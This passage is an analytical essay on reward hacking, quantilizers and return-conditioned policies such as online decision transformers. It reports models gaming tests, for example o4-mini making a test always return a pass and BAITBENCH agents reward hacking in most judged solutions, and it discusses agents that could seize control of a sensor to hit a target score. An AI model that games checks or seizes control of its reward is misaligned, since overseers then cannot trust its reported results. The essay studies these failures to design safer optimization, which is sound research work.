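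METR's time horizon, another summary of many passes and failures, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR normally marks an attempt as a failure if the model cheats by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. With cheating attempts marked as failures, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

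When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, so it must have flagged every attempt on them. A policy trained on those attempts would have no honest example to copy. The gaming share is 100% when g(u) is zero, even if e is small elsewhere in the log. Marking cheating attempts as failures amounts to correcting the proxy before anyone uses it, which helps only to the extent that METR detects the cheating.

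### What a theorem about hackable proxies implies

A proxy that never ranked two policies in the opposite order to the true reward would make all of this unnecessary. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy unhackable. They prove that, when policies can choose their actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

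The proof is geometric. A policy's expected return depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state. With these frequencies as coordinates, policies with equal expected proxy return lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with equal expected true return. Where two such surfaces cross at an angle, some nearby policies have a higher proxy return and a lower true return. Such policies exist unless the surfaces coincide.

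Restricting the set of policies does not rule out reversals if the remaining set still has volume in this space. Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds for the set of policies whose return is within some margin of the best. By the same reasoning, it holds for the set of all policies with an expected proxy return between 55 and 65, so a band of moderate scores can also contain reversals.

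Policies with a proxy return of exactly 60 are all tied, so the proxy can't put any two of them in the wrong order and is technically unhackable among them. Their true returns can still differ, so this offers no protection unless the proxy return completely determines the true return.

With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, and they make it possible to see what a fixed target does. In the paper's example of a robot with three rooms to clean, each clean room is worth one point of true return. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable:

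| Proxy return | Rooms cleaned | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or the kitchen only | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | Attic or bedroom, with or without the kitchen | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | Attic and bedroom, with or without the kitchen | 2 or 3 |

Even when the proxy is unhackable, policies with the same proxy score can differ in true return. But the worst policy at each score has at least as high a true return as the best policy at the score below, so lowering the target can never improve the true return. A moderate target can therefore help only if the proxy is hackable.

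If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. One that cleans only the other two rooms has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2, so a target of 0 might give a better result than a target of 1, but it might also give a robot that cleans nothing. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking." The theorem does not help to choose between the two targets, because it concerns which policies exist, and the outcome depends on which policies are common in the log at each score.

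They conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting either the set of possible policies or the optimization. In practice, a return-conditioned policy has fewer options because it imitates its log, so the source of the log matters.

### Data from careful demonstrators

A defender of moderate targets can reply that gaming will be rare if careful demonstrators produce the data. If people who understand the goal operate the office robots by remote control, they have no reason to hide dirt under rugs, so e should be close to zero. The gaming share will then be small at any score that honest shifts often reach.

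Careful data collection helps most at scores where honest trajectories are plentiful, which favors middling targets over high ones. Suppose that better supervision cuts gaming from 100 shifts in 10,000 to ten, without changing how the gaming shifts score. In the office where robots carry 60 rugs, gaming's share of the shifts that score between 55 and 65 falls from 23% to 3%. In the office with unlimited rugs, its share of the shifts that score between 95 and 100 falls only from 95% to 64%, because nine gaming shifts still outnumber five honest ones.

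The reply assumes that demonstrators stay careful when the task is too hard for them. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to their arithmetic task from o4-mini, a capable OpenAI model, and kept the ones that passed the test. The model occasionally cheated without being asked to when it could not find a solution, for example by making the test always return a pass. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining solutions were cheats, which the filter could not remove because they passed the test.

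The gaming share averages 1.2%, and models that had only imitated these solutions started out with a cheating rate near zero, though further training on the proxy adds new behavior to the data. But a policy chooses its actions for each problem, and the cheats came from problems that o4-mini couldn't solve. If similar problems have few honest passes to imitate, the gaming share on them may be far higher than the average. Khalifa and colleagues could remove every cheat before training because they had an exact check of the arithmetic. An operator with such a check would not have to rely on a moderate target.

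Another assumption is that the demonstrators are careful people, or something equally reliable. AI agents increasingly produce such logs, and their base rate of gaming can be high. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. Prompts that asked the agents to consider validity did not reliably reduce this, so asking an agent to be careful may not be enough to make e small. The tasks were built to tempt the agents, so the 57.1% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work, and the rate varied from 16.3% to 82.5% between types of task.

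Careful people can also cause the problem themselves if they value something other than what the proxy measures. Dee and colleagues found that official incentives, such as performance pay and school ratings, did not explain the inflated exam scores. They suggest that an important motive was teachers' wish to spare students the consequences of failing. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. Manipulation fell by roughly 80% when the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring exams just below the cutoffs, and disappeared once teachers from other schools did the grading.

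Finally, gaming can be rare overall but common at the target. The teachers left about 94% of the core exams alone, so an inspector would have found little wrong by checking exams at random, but much more by checking only those with a score of 65.

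## The case for quantilizers and how much of it carries over

The case for quantilizers also starts from errors that are rare in a log as a whole but perhaps common among the selected episodes. Jessica Taylor's argument assumes that the proxy overrates trajectories by at most k on average under the base distribution, and that nobody knows which trajectories it overrates. If k is 0.6 patches and an office logged 10,000 shifts over the year, the sensor counted up to 6,000 patches too many. The operator cannot tell whether it overcounted by about half a patch on every shift or by 60 patches on each of 100 shifts.

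### The limit on expected cost

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the top tenth of the log. Let D(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ under the base distribution and Q(τ) its probability under the quantilizer. Trajectories below the cutoff get a probability of zero. Those above it keep their relative frequencies, but their probabilities now have to add up to 1 instead of 0.1, so each becomes ten times as likely. (Trajectories tied at the cutoff share whatever probability is left.) For every trajectory, therefore,

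Q(τ) ≤ D(τ)/q

Assume for now that the proxy never underrates a trajectory, so that c is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(τ) and adding up over all trajectories gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q ≤ k/q

MIRI states this result as a limit on expected cost, which is at most ten times that of the base distribution for q = 0.1 and at most a hundred times for q = 0.01. In the office, even if all 6,000 miscounted patches belong to the top 1,000 shifts, the sensor overcounts those shifts by an average of only six patches each.

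The derivation works for any set of trajectories, not just the top of the log. Sampling from a set with base probability p makes each trajectory in it 1/p times as likely, so the expected cost is at most k/p. The same limit holds for shifts that scored between 45 and 55, or that took place on a Tuesday. A moderate target therefore gets this protection because the trajectories that meet it are common, not because the target is moderate.

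The table applies the limit to an office where scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, again with k = 0.6. The last column is the average proxy return minus the largest possible average cost. The average true return cannot be lower than this.

| Shifts selected | Share of log | Average proxy return | Largest average cost | Guaranteed true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
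| All | 100% | 50.0 | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| 45 to 55 | 38% | 50.0 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Above 53.0 | 38% | 60.0 | 1.6 | 58.4 |
| 25 to 35 | 6.1% | 31.5 | 9.9 | 21.6 |
| 65 to 75 | 6.1% | 68.5 | 9.9 | 58.6 |
| Above 65.5 | 6.1% | 69.8 | 9.9 | 59.9 |
| 75 to 85 | 0.6% | 77.9 | 100 | None |

Scores of 25 to 35 are as common as scores of 65 to 75, so the limit on cost is the same for both ranges. Scores of 75 to 85 are well below the maximum of 100, but they are so rare that the limit is higher than the readings and therefore guarantees nothing.

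A return-conditioned policy normally aims at a single score, which is rarer than any of these bands. About 0.5% of the shifts in this office scored 70 to the nearest patch, so the largest possible average cost at that target is about 110 patches. A trained network blurs neighboring scores together, so its behavior probably covers a wider band, but nobody can determine that band's width from the network. An operator who wants a limit of the form k/p can draw each target at random from the logged returns within a chosen band.

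If the band has no upper end, the same procedure produces a quantilizer. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a research proposal by Benjamin Kolb, notes that sampling trajectories whose return exceeds a threshold is a form of quantilization. This matters because quantilizers are otherwise hard to build. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

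### Why the top fraction beats a middle band in the worst case

Taylor also proved that, under these assumptions, no other strategy offers a better guarantee. An adversary who sees the strategy can place the proxy's errors anywhere, provided their average cost under the base distribution is k. If t is the largest factor by which the strategy raises the probability of any trajectory, and τ* is a trajectory that it raises by that factor, the adversary can give τ* a cost of k/D(τ*) and every other trajectory a cost of zero. The average cost under the base distribution is then k, and the strategy's expected cost is t·k.

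The worst-case cost therefore depends only on t. The quantilizer has the highest expected proxy return of any strategy that makes no trajectory more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. It gives the highest-scoring trajectories as much probability as this limit allows, then continues down the ranking until no probability is left.

The same reasoning counts against a middle band. A middle band and a top fraction with the same share of the log have the same t, so they have the same worst-case cost. Leaving out the highest scores lowers the proxy return without reducing that cost, because the adversary can put all the errors inside the band. In the table, the band from 45 to 55 guarantees ten fewer patches than an equally large top fraction.

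For the band from 65 to 75, however, the loss is only 1.3 patches. The band shares most of its shifts with the top 6.1%, since both contain everything from 65.5 to 75. But the band also contains shifts between 65 and 65.5, while the top 6.1% contains shifts above 75, whose readings are about 13 patches higher. The band therefore gives a better true return if the sensor overrates the shifts above 75 by at least 13 patches more than it overrates those between 65 and 65.5. An operator who suspects that rugs explain many of the highest readings might reasonably believe this.

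### When it pays to cut off the top

A quantilizer can still select the most extreme trajectories in the log. An agent could avoid them by sampling between the 90th and the 99th percentile, or by taking the action at the 99th percentile every time. Under the worst-case argument, both are worse than quantilizing, but only because the argument assumes no knowledge of where the errors are. If the proxy becomes less accurate quickly enough as scores rise, cutting off the top can give the best guarantee. An operator who knows the full distributions of the true return and the error has no reason to sample, and can always aim for the score with the highest expected true return.

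The earlier model, in which 99% of trajectories have small errors and 1% have very large ones, shows how valuable this knowledge can be.

| Trajectories selected | Share of log | Average proxy return | Share with large errors | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U of 3 or more | 0.7% | 6.78 | 51% | 1.35 |
| U from 2.66 to 3.34 | 0.7% | 2.92 | 3% | 2.25 |
| U of exactly 3 | – | 3.00 | 4% | 2.31 |

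The first two selections are equally common, so the worst-case argument favors the one with the higher proxy return. But that selection has a much lower true return, because about half of its trajectories have large errors. In this model, the quantilizer's average true return is about 1.8 at its best cutoff, which keeps everything above 2.3, whereas the best single target gives 2.46.

But the best single target is sensitive to mistakes about the error distribution. An operator who wrongly believes that only one trajectory in 10,000 has a large error would aim for about 4.7, where the expected true return is in fact only about 0.5.

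A quantilizer needs less information than a return target because it can be set without knowing where the proxy's errors are. In this model, the proxy overrates trajectories by about 0.24 on average, counting underrated trajectories as zero. Someone who knew only this number and the distribution of proxy scores would get the best guarantee by keeping the top-scoring 29% of trajectories. That choice guarantees an average true return of at least 0.62. The actual average is 1.04, which is less than half of what the best target yields.

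The operator cannot choose between a middle band and a top fraction from k alone. In both offices with 100 gaming shifts in 10,000, k is at most 1, because the sensor cannot overrate a shift by more than 100 patches. But a band from 55 to 65 avoids nearly all the gaming in the office where rugs are unlimited and contains most of it in the office where each robot carries about 60 rugs. The operator needs some evidence about how gaming works before choosing a middle band over a top fraction.

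Cutting off the top also assumes that an ordinary result is good enough. That may be true for a robot that stacks blocks, but not for an AI asked to cure cancer. If the base distribution consists of human actions, plans that cure cancer will be rare in it. A band that excludes rare plans excludes the cure, and a selection narrow enough to consist mostly of such plans has a very small p, so the bound k/p guarantees almost nothing. Quantilizers have the same problem, which is why Taylor's title specifies "limited optimization".

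### Where the guarantee fails

Even when its assumptions hold, a quantilizer can produce poor results. If q is too large, it mostly selects mediocre trajectories, and if q is too small, it may select only trajectories that exploit the proxy. In some tasks no value of q works, because every way to get a high score does a lot of harm. One variation would select every action whose score is within some margin of the highest, instead of a fixed fraction of the log. This makes mediocre results less likely but exploitation more likely, because the margin may contain only a few extreme actions.

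The bound also changes if the proxy can underrate trajectories. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends it to a proxy that underrates any action by at most some amount b. In the notation used here, the limit on the quantilizer's expected cost becomes

k/q + b(1 − q)/q

With k = 0.6, q = 0.1 and b = 5, the limit rises from 6 patches to 51, because k is now a net average in which underrated shifts can offset overrated ones. If the sensor underrates 9,000 shifts by five patches each and overrates the other 1,000 by 51, its average error over the log is still 0.6, but a quantilizer that selects those 1,000 shifts has an average error of 51 patches. An operator who can limit the average overrating without subtracting the underrated shifts gets the original limit back.

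Carey shows that if there is no limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action, no quantilizer with q below 1 has any guarantee, and only exact imitation of the base distribution guarantees an expected true return of at least E_D[U] − k. Carey also considers a proxy that can underrate actions without limit but never overrates one by more than a fixed amount C. A maximizer is then guaranteed a true return of at least the highest proxy return minus C, and Carey's proof implies that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating.

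MIRI also says that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. Large benefits in the base distribution may offset equally large harms, and selecting on a proxy that measures neither could keep the harms but lose the benefits. A moderate return target carries the same risk because it also changes the mixture of trajectories.

### Repeated shifts and chance events

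The limit holds for one draw, but a robot works many shifts. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each shift, the limit of k/p still applies to the average shift. Harm that depends on a combination of shifts can grow much faster. Suppose that robots skip the kitchen in 10% of logged shifts, at random, and that food attracts mice only if the kitchen is skipped three nights in a row. This would happen in one in 1,000 runs of three nights. If a target happens to select exactly the shifts that skipped the kitchen, it happens in every run. A skip on any one night is then ten times as likely as before, but three in a row are 1,000 times as likely.

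Chance events within a shift can also break the limit, even though a return-conditioned policy considers the whole episode. At each step, conditioning on a return of u multiplies the probability of an action by P(u | s, a)/P(u | s). In a deterministic environment, the action fully determines the next state, so the numerator at one step equals the denominator at the next. Multiplying these factors over a trajectory that earns u leaves only 1/P(u), which is the factor 1/p from the derivation above. In a random environment, the next state also depends on chance, so the terms no longer cancel.

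Suppose that one logged shift in ten scored 90, and that the vacuum jams by chance halfway through one shift in 100. Of the logged shifts with a jam, one in 1,000 still scored 90, always by using rugs. A jam followed by the use of rugs therefore occurred in one logged shift in 100,000. A policy with a target of 90 will copy that behavior every time the vacuum jams, so the same sequence occurs in one shift in 100. That makes it 1,000 times as likely, even though p is about 0.1 and the limit would allow only a factor of ten.

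Kolb notes that with random dynamics, choosing actions this way usually does not sample trajectories from the intended distribution, and it can make the agent seek or avoid risk depending on the situation. Taylor's original proposal avoids this problem by ranking policies by their expected score, but Kolb considers that infeasible to implement as a choice of individual actions. So the k/p limit carries over fully to a return-conditioned policy only if chance plays little part in the task.

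### Early experiments with quantilizing agents

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an early analysis of quantilizing in reinforcement learning. Its agent observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each state. In a fraction f of the states, called corrupt, the observed reward may differ from the true one. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

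The analysis assumes that the agent can reach and remain in any state, and that high rewards are plentiful. For every threshold δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states must have a true reward of δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most f/(1 − δ), by the same step that gives k/p. In the worst case, corrupt states are worth nothing and the others are worth exactly δ, so the expected true reward per step is at least

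δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ))

This is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best threshold δ is about 0.97, and the agent loses at most about 0.06 of the highest possible reward per step. Under the same conditions, agents that maximize the observed reward can lose nearly all of the highest possible reward.

Everitt and colleagues point out that randomizing helps because maximizers tend to seek out corrupt states. It would achieve nothing if those states were scattered at random. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, for example, an agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets, which earned about 20% more than winning the race. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilizing agent could give up about 20% of the score and choose among many winning strategies. A return target set at a typical winner's score might do the same, if few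 of the logged boats got that score by circling for part of the race.

The theorem covers agents that can stay in one state, but most tasks require an agent to keep moving. Everitt and colleagues warn against sampling from the policies with the highest scores, because many routes may lead to a single corrupt state and most of the sampled policies might use that state. Their general agent samples only among policies that draw their reward from different states. They regard it as unsuitable for practical use, and its guarantee is often weak. A return-conditioned policy lacks this safeguard. If many logged robots reached the same broken sensor by different routes, the policy treats each route as a separate trajectory.

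Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles worth 0.1. They compared quantilizing agents with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, and with softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions more randomly. The figures are average true rewards per step over 100 runs of a million steps each.

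| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agents did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs, because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt tile stayed there. Choosing evenly among the corrupt tile and the goals would give 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these values, but with one goal they are far lower at the higher thresholds, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain why. The formula recommends δ = 0.8 for this grid, which was the worst of the three settings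 with one goal. The theorem assumes that high rewards are plentiful, which is not true of this grid.

Carey tested quantilizers on three harder tasks, using episodes recorded by people. In Mountain Car, a car has to get over a hill to a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained on the proxies parked on the hill in Mountain Car, fell over in Hopper and trapped the ball in Video Pinball. The quantilizers imitated only the top-scoring fraction of the recorded episodes, and they got a higher true reward than those agents on all three tasks.

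Imitating all the episodes was a tougher comparison. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Carey's abstract is more favorable and states that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. Video Pinball is also the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applies. Carey notes that a real quantilizer has only a sample from the base distribution and only approximates the distribution it should follow. The top 1% is 38 episodes for Hopper but only about four of the 380 pinball games, and a network trained on so few examples may imitate them badly.

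### Whether selection adds anything to imitation

These results bear on a more general argument in the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, that a quantilizer sampling from a generative model has little advantage over the model itself. A generative model is trained to produce outputs like its training data, such as text that resembles human writing. The post argues that to the extent selection makes the outputs more capable, it also makes them less typical of the data, and so more dangerous. Selection also takes a lot of computation. Finding an output in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples, and the post suggests that a larger model might be a better use of that computation.

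One commenter on the post replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that do not start from a generative model, and need not be safer than the generative model itself. The commenter is more worried that the training data may be unsafe. They also suggest that training a second model on the filtered outputs could remove the need for repeated sampling. Another commenter points out that when the data include rewards, building a quantilizer is trivial, because the model can be conditioned on a reward in the top 5%. A return-conditioned policy works this way, so the objection about computation largely does not apply to it.

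The objection about safety remains, and the office figures show when selection is worth its risk. A quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation if

E_Q[U] − E_D[U] > k(1/q − 1)

The left side is the gain in proxy return and the right side is the increase in the largest possible cost. Selecting the top tenth of shifts raises the average reading by about 17.5 patches, so it has a better guarantee than imitation when k is below about 1.9. If the sensor overrates the average shift by more than that, the operator can guarantee more by imitating the whole log. The band from 45 to 55 has no gain in proxy return, so its guarantee is worse than that of imitation for every positive k. Choosing the band over imitation makes sense only if the operator has reason to think that the errors lie outside it.

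## When the agent retrains on its own episodes or plans to hit the target

All the calculations so far assume a fixed log. An operator may instead add the robot's own shifts to the log and keep retraining, because a policy that only imitates old shifts cannot do much better than the best of them. The target then also affects the base distribution, since it determines which shifts enter the log next.

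### The online decision transformer

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, extended the decision transformer in this way. Their policy first learns from recorded episodes, as before. The program then fills a store, called a replay buffer, with the highest-scoring of those episodes and repeats three steps:

1. The policy runs one whole episode with a set target return.
2. The new episode replaces the oldest one in the buffer.
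3. The policy trains on the buffer, where each episode carries the return that it actually earned.

The relabeling in the last step matters because policies often miss their targets. If the operator asks for 90 and the robot earns 40, relabeling turns the shift into an example of how to earn 40. In a test on the simulated robot Hopper, a version without relabeling soon stopped improving. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) describes the agent's own data gradually replacing the original data.

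The policy also chooses its actions partly at random, and training keeps the average randomness from falling too low. *OnDeFog* (2026), which builds on this method, notes that the randomness lets the agent explore states missing from the original data. Random actions can also lead the agent to an exploit that no logged robot used, and so add that exploit to the log.

This procedure is a poor fit for moderate targets. The buffer starts with only the top-scoring episodes, so examples of middling scores may be gone before the agent adds any of its own. Zheng and colleagues also set the target during online training to twice an expert's return. After this training, the target had little effect. The Hopper policy's return had previously risen with the target up to about 0.85 on their scale, but now it leveled off at a target of about 0.1. They suggest that the retrained network had concentrated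 on a narrow range of returns, and perhaps on a single behavior. An operator who asked that network for half its best score would probably get close to its best score anyway. The operator therefore has to use a moderate target throughout the online phase, because one introduced afterwards may have no effect.

### Where a new exploit goes

Sam Marks, in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, argues that agents of this kind may improve on their demonstrators while keeping some of the safety of imitation. If the people in the original data never knocked over a vase, an agent that imitates them is unlikely to do so, even if the reward function would reward it. Marks accepts that this protection can wear off, since an agent left online for long enough could come to treat broken vases or reward hacking as normal. How quickly that happens depends on how the operator sets the target,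 and Marks lists three options:

- A fixed return that the operator would be happy with. Marks compares this to a satisficer.
- A percentile of past returns, such as the 95th, which the program recalculates as the log changes. Marks considers this an implementation of a quantilizer and is most excited about it.
- A bias towards high returns, for example in proportion to exp(return). Marks is more nervous about this one, because it can favor an action with a very high reward even if the action is rare in the data.

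Suppose an office log holds 10,000 shifts whose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best shift without tampering scored about 88, and about 242 shifts scored 60. Then a robot happens to tape over its camera lens at the start of a shift and scores 100.

With a fixed target of 60, an ideal imitator ignores the taped shift, because that shift did not score 60.

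With exponential weighting, the exploit dominates the policy immediately. Relative to its frequency in the log, a shift with a 12-point lead becomes e¹², or about 160,000, times as likely. Even if all 9,999 other shifts had matched the best honest score of 88, the policy would use the tape about 94% of the time. The result depends heavily on the reward's scale, and dividing every return by ten would bring that figure below 1%. Marks shows that this weighting gives the same policy as maximizing expected return minus a penalty for moving away from the base distribution, so dividing the returns by ten is equivalent to making that penalty ten times as strong.

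Marks considers an agent with a percentile target, the top 5% of 10,000 stored episodes. One of those 500 top episodes is an exploit. A retrained policy that always used the exploit would be a very bad model of the other 499, so training should make the exploit only slightly more likely. The agent will then repeat it occasionally, and gamed episodes will gradually fill more of the top 5%. Marks concludes that the shift to gaming should not be rapid, so people would have a chance to notice and correct it.

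This assumes that the agent draws from the whole top 5%. Marks's original description of the method instead sets the target at exactly the 95th percentile, about 66 in this office. An agent with that target would ignore the tape until taped shifts made up more than 5% of the log. The 95th percentile would then jump from an honest score to 100, and the agent would use the tape every time.

### How fast the exploit spreads

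In a simple model of repeated retraining, the robots work 10,000 new shifts with the current policy each round, these shifts replace the entire log, and the policy retrains to imitate the new log perfectly. By the gaming-share formula, gaming becomes more common in the log if a gaming shift is more likely than an honest one to meet the target.

With a top-5% target, every taped shift meets the target but at most one honest shift in 20 does, so taped shifts can become 20 times as common with each replacement. With a fixed target of 60, the shift that scored 100 has no influence. But a robot that tapes its lens partway through a shift can score 60, so the table also includes one such shift alongside the 242 honest ones at the start.

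| Times the log has been replaced | Gaming share, top-5% target | Gaming share, target of 60, every attempt hits | Gaming share, target of 60, honest attempts miss half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.4% | 21% |
| 8 | 100% | 0.4% | 51% |

If every attempt hits the fixed target, the share of gamed shifts at that target stays the same on average, because the new shifts are gamed as often as the old ones they imitate. The first replacement raises the number of gamed shifts in the whole log from one to about 41, but later replacements leave it there on average. A fixed target can still cause a lot of gaming from the start. In the office where each robot carried about 60 rugs, one replacement with targets from 55 to 65 would raise gaming from 1% to 23% of the whole log, and it would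 stay there.

In the last column, taped attempts always score exactly 60, but half of the honest attempts land a little above or below it. Relabeling then files the misses under other scores, while every taped shift still counts as an example of how to score 60. After n replacements,

gaming odds = initial odds × (hit rate of gaming attempts / hit rate of honest attempts)ⁿ

A fixed target therefore favors whichever behavior reaches it most reliably. If the exploit were harder to control than the intended behavior, gaming would gradually disappear instead.

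An online decision transformer retrains after every episode, much sooner than if it waited for a full replacement. With the top-5% target, each new shift has an E/500 chance of being gamed, where E is the number of taped shifts in the log. On average, E grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 500 new shifts. It reaches about 20 after 1,500 shifts and 148 after 2,500, and fills the top 5% after about 3,100. Marks is right that the change starts slowly, but the gaming share rises from 30% to 100% in about the last 600 shifts.

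A single exploit can also fill the top 5% sooner when the log is smaller. Zheng and colleagues stored only 1,000 episodes for tasks such as Hopper, so their top 5% would contain 50 episodes, and an exploit could fill it after about 200 new episodes.

Marks suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human demonstrations. In this model that would not stop the exploit. A taped shift produces one copy per 500 new shifts on average and stays in the log until 5,000 newer shifts have replaced the agent's half, so it leaves about ten copies. The agent's own shifts would have to make up less than 5% of the log for a taped shift to leave fewer than one copy on average.

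A percentile target also stops being moderate as the log improves. After one replacement, every shift in the log resembles the original top 5%. The next target selects the top 5% of those, and by the third round the agent is selecting what was originally the top one in 8,000. The quantilizer's limit on expected harm loosens at the same rate, from 20 times the original average to 400 and then 8,000 times.

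But a rising target can remove some exploits from the log. Robots that run out of rugs at 60 patches never reach the top 5% in this office, which starts at about 66, so their shifts disappear from the log. A fixed target of 60 would keep those shifts. The safer method therefore depends on what scores the exploits get.

### One outlier and throttled exploits

A commenter on the post disputes that an exploit would spread slowly. They argue that a generative agent learns a model of its environment, and that a single observation can change such a model. Psychologists test for this kind of learning by moving the reward in a maze. An animal that has learned the layout can go straight to the new place after finding the reward there once, while one acting from habit keeps returning to the old place for a while.

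In the commenter's example, an agent has seen returns that follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. It aims for the 95th percentile, which the commenter puts at 112 (it is actually about 125, but this doesn't affect the argument). The agent then earns 10,000 in one episode by gaming the reward. The commenter thinks it should conclude that the bell curve was wrong and that far higher returns are possible. Its estimate of the 95th percentile would jump, and its behavior would change instantly.

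Marks replies that a program, not the agent, calculates the percentile from the stored episodes, and one outlier among 10,000 can move the 95th percentile by only about one place in the ranking. This answers the objection for Marks's method, but it would not for a language model whose operator asked for "an excellent shift" and left the model to decide what score that meant.

The commenter's other objection applies directly to moderate targets. An exploit may give an agent enough control over its score to set it to any value. A robot that controls the sensor's output could hold the reading at exactly 60, while one that actually cleans might finish at 57 or 64. If the agent's goal is to hit 60, the exploit is the better plan. The commenter suggests that an agent could first seize complete control and then give up reward until it reached the requested value. In that case, a moderate target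 would encourage the behavior it was meant to prevent.

They also point out that getting a modest score can sometimes take a lot of effort. An agent that has just discovered an exploit may not know how reliable it is, so it might have to try as hard as possible to be sure of a mediocre result. An agent that has fallen behind its target might use an exploit to catch up.

Marks answers that the commenter has the wrong kind of agent in mind, one that tries to maximize the probability of getting a given return R. An online decision transformer instead tries to behave like past episodes that got R. If 242 honest shifts and one taped shift scored 60, such a policy, given a target of 60, uses the tape about once in 243 shifts, even if the tape would work every time.

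### Which objections apply to an imitator

Marks's distinction between the two agents is correct for a single round of training in a deterministic environment. It becomes weaker when outcomes are partly random and the agent retrains many times. Conditioning on a return of u multiplies the old frequency of each action by P(u | s, a), its probability of leading to that return. If the next log consists entirely of that policy's episodes, the new policy multiplies by this probability again. For a single decision with a fixed target u, the result after n rounds is

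πₙ(a | s, u) ∝ β(a | s) · P(u | s, a)ⁿ

As n grows, the probability of choosing the action most likely to reach u approaches 1. The result is the commenter's agent, even though no single round of training maximizes anything. The doubling in the last column of the table is an example, since the taped attempts always reach 60 and the honest ones reach it half the time.

The objection about throttled exploits therefore still applies to an imitator, but more weakly. An ideal imitator has to wait until some episode happens to use the exploit and earn the target return. In the table, gaming then takes eight replacements, or 80,000 shifts, to reach half. A planner that knew about the tape and wanted to score exactly 60 would use it on the next shift.

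Even without planning or retraining, an imitator can also turn to an exploit when it falls behind its target, as in the earlier example of the jammed vacuum.

The objection about a single outlier applies to an agent that forms its own view of which returns are possible and acts on it. The commenter's related worry, that someone could tell a capable model about an exploit so it wouldn't have to discover it, applies to the same kind of agent. A policy built on a language model might learn of exploits this way, but a small network trained only on robot logs cannot.

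It is hard to tell from the outside which kind of agent training has produced. Marks acknowledges that a network could learn to imitate people by planning three steps ahead in a humanlike model of the world, and that a small change, such as planning four steps ahead, might alter its behavior unexpectedly. But Marks argues that this network would plan to act in a way typical of the requested return, not to obtain that return. The commenter thinks larger models do more implicit planning, and that this makes sudden changes in behavior more likely.

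A commenter on the forum post *decision transformer tool ais are secret agent ais* takes a middle position, arguing that a model trained on fixed data is less goal-directed than one that repeatedly reinforces its own samples, but still somewhat so, because it has to simulate the goal-directed agents in its data. Repeated training improves the quality of the samples and reduces their variety. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety when their retrained policy stopped responding to most changes in its target.

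Some later methods abandon pure imitation. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) finds that relabeling interferes with standard reinforcement learning algorithms and makes training unstable, so it removes relabeling and trains the policy directly to earn more reward. Marks expected this kind of finetuning to make agents more capable but probably ruin their safety advantages. After such finetuning, the policy still takes the operator's target as an input, but training has pushed it towards high reward, so there is no particular reason to expect the policy to behave like ordinary episodes with that score.

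### The experiments Marks proposed

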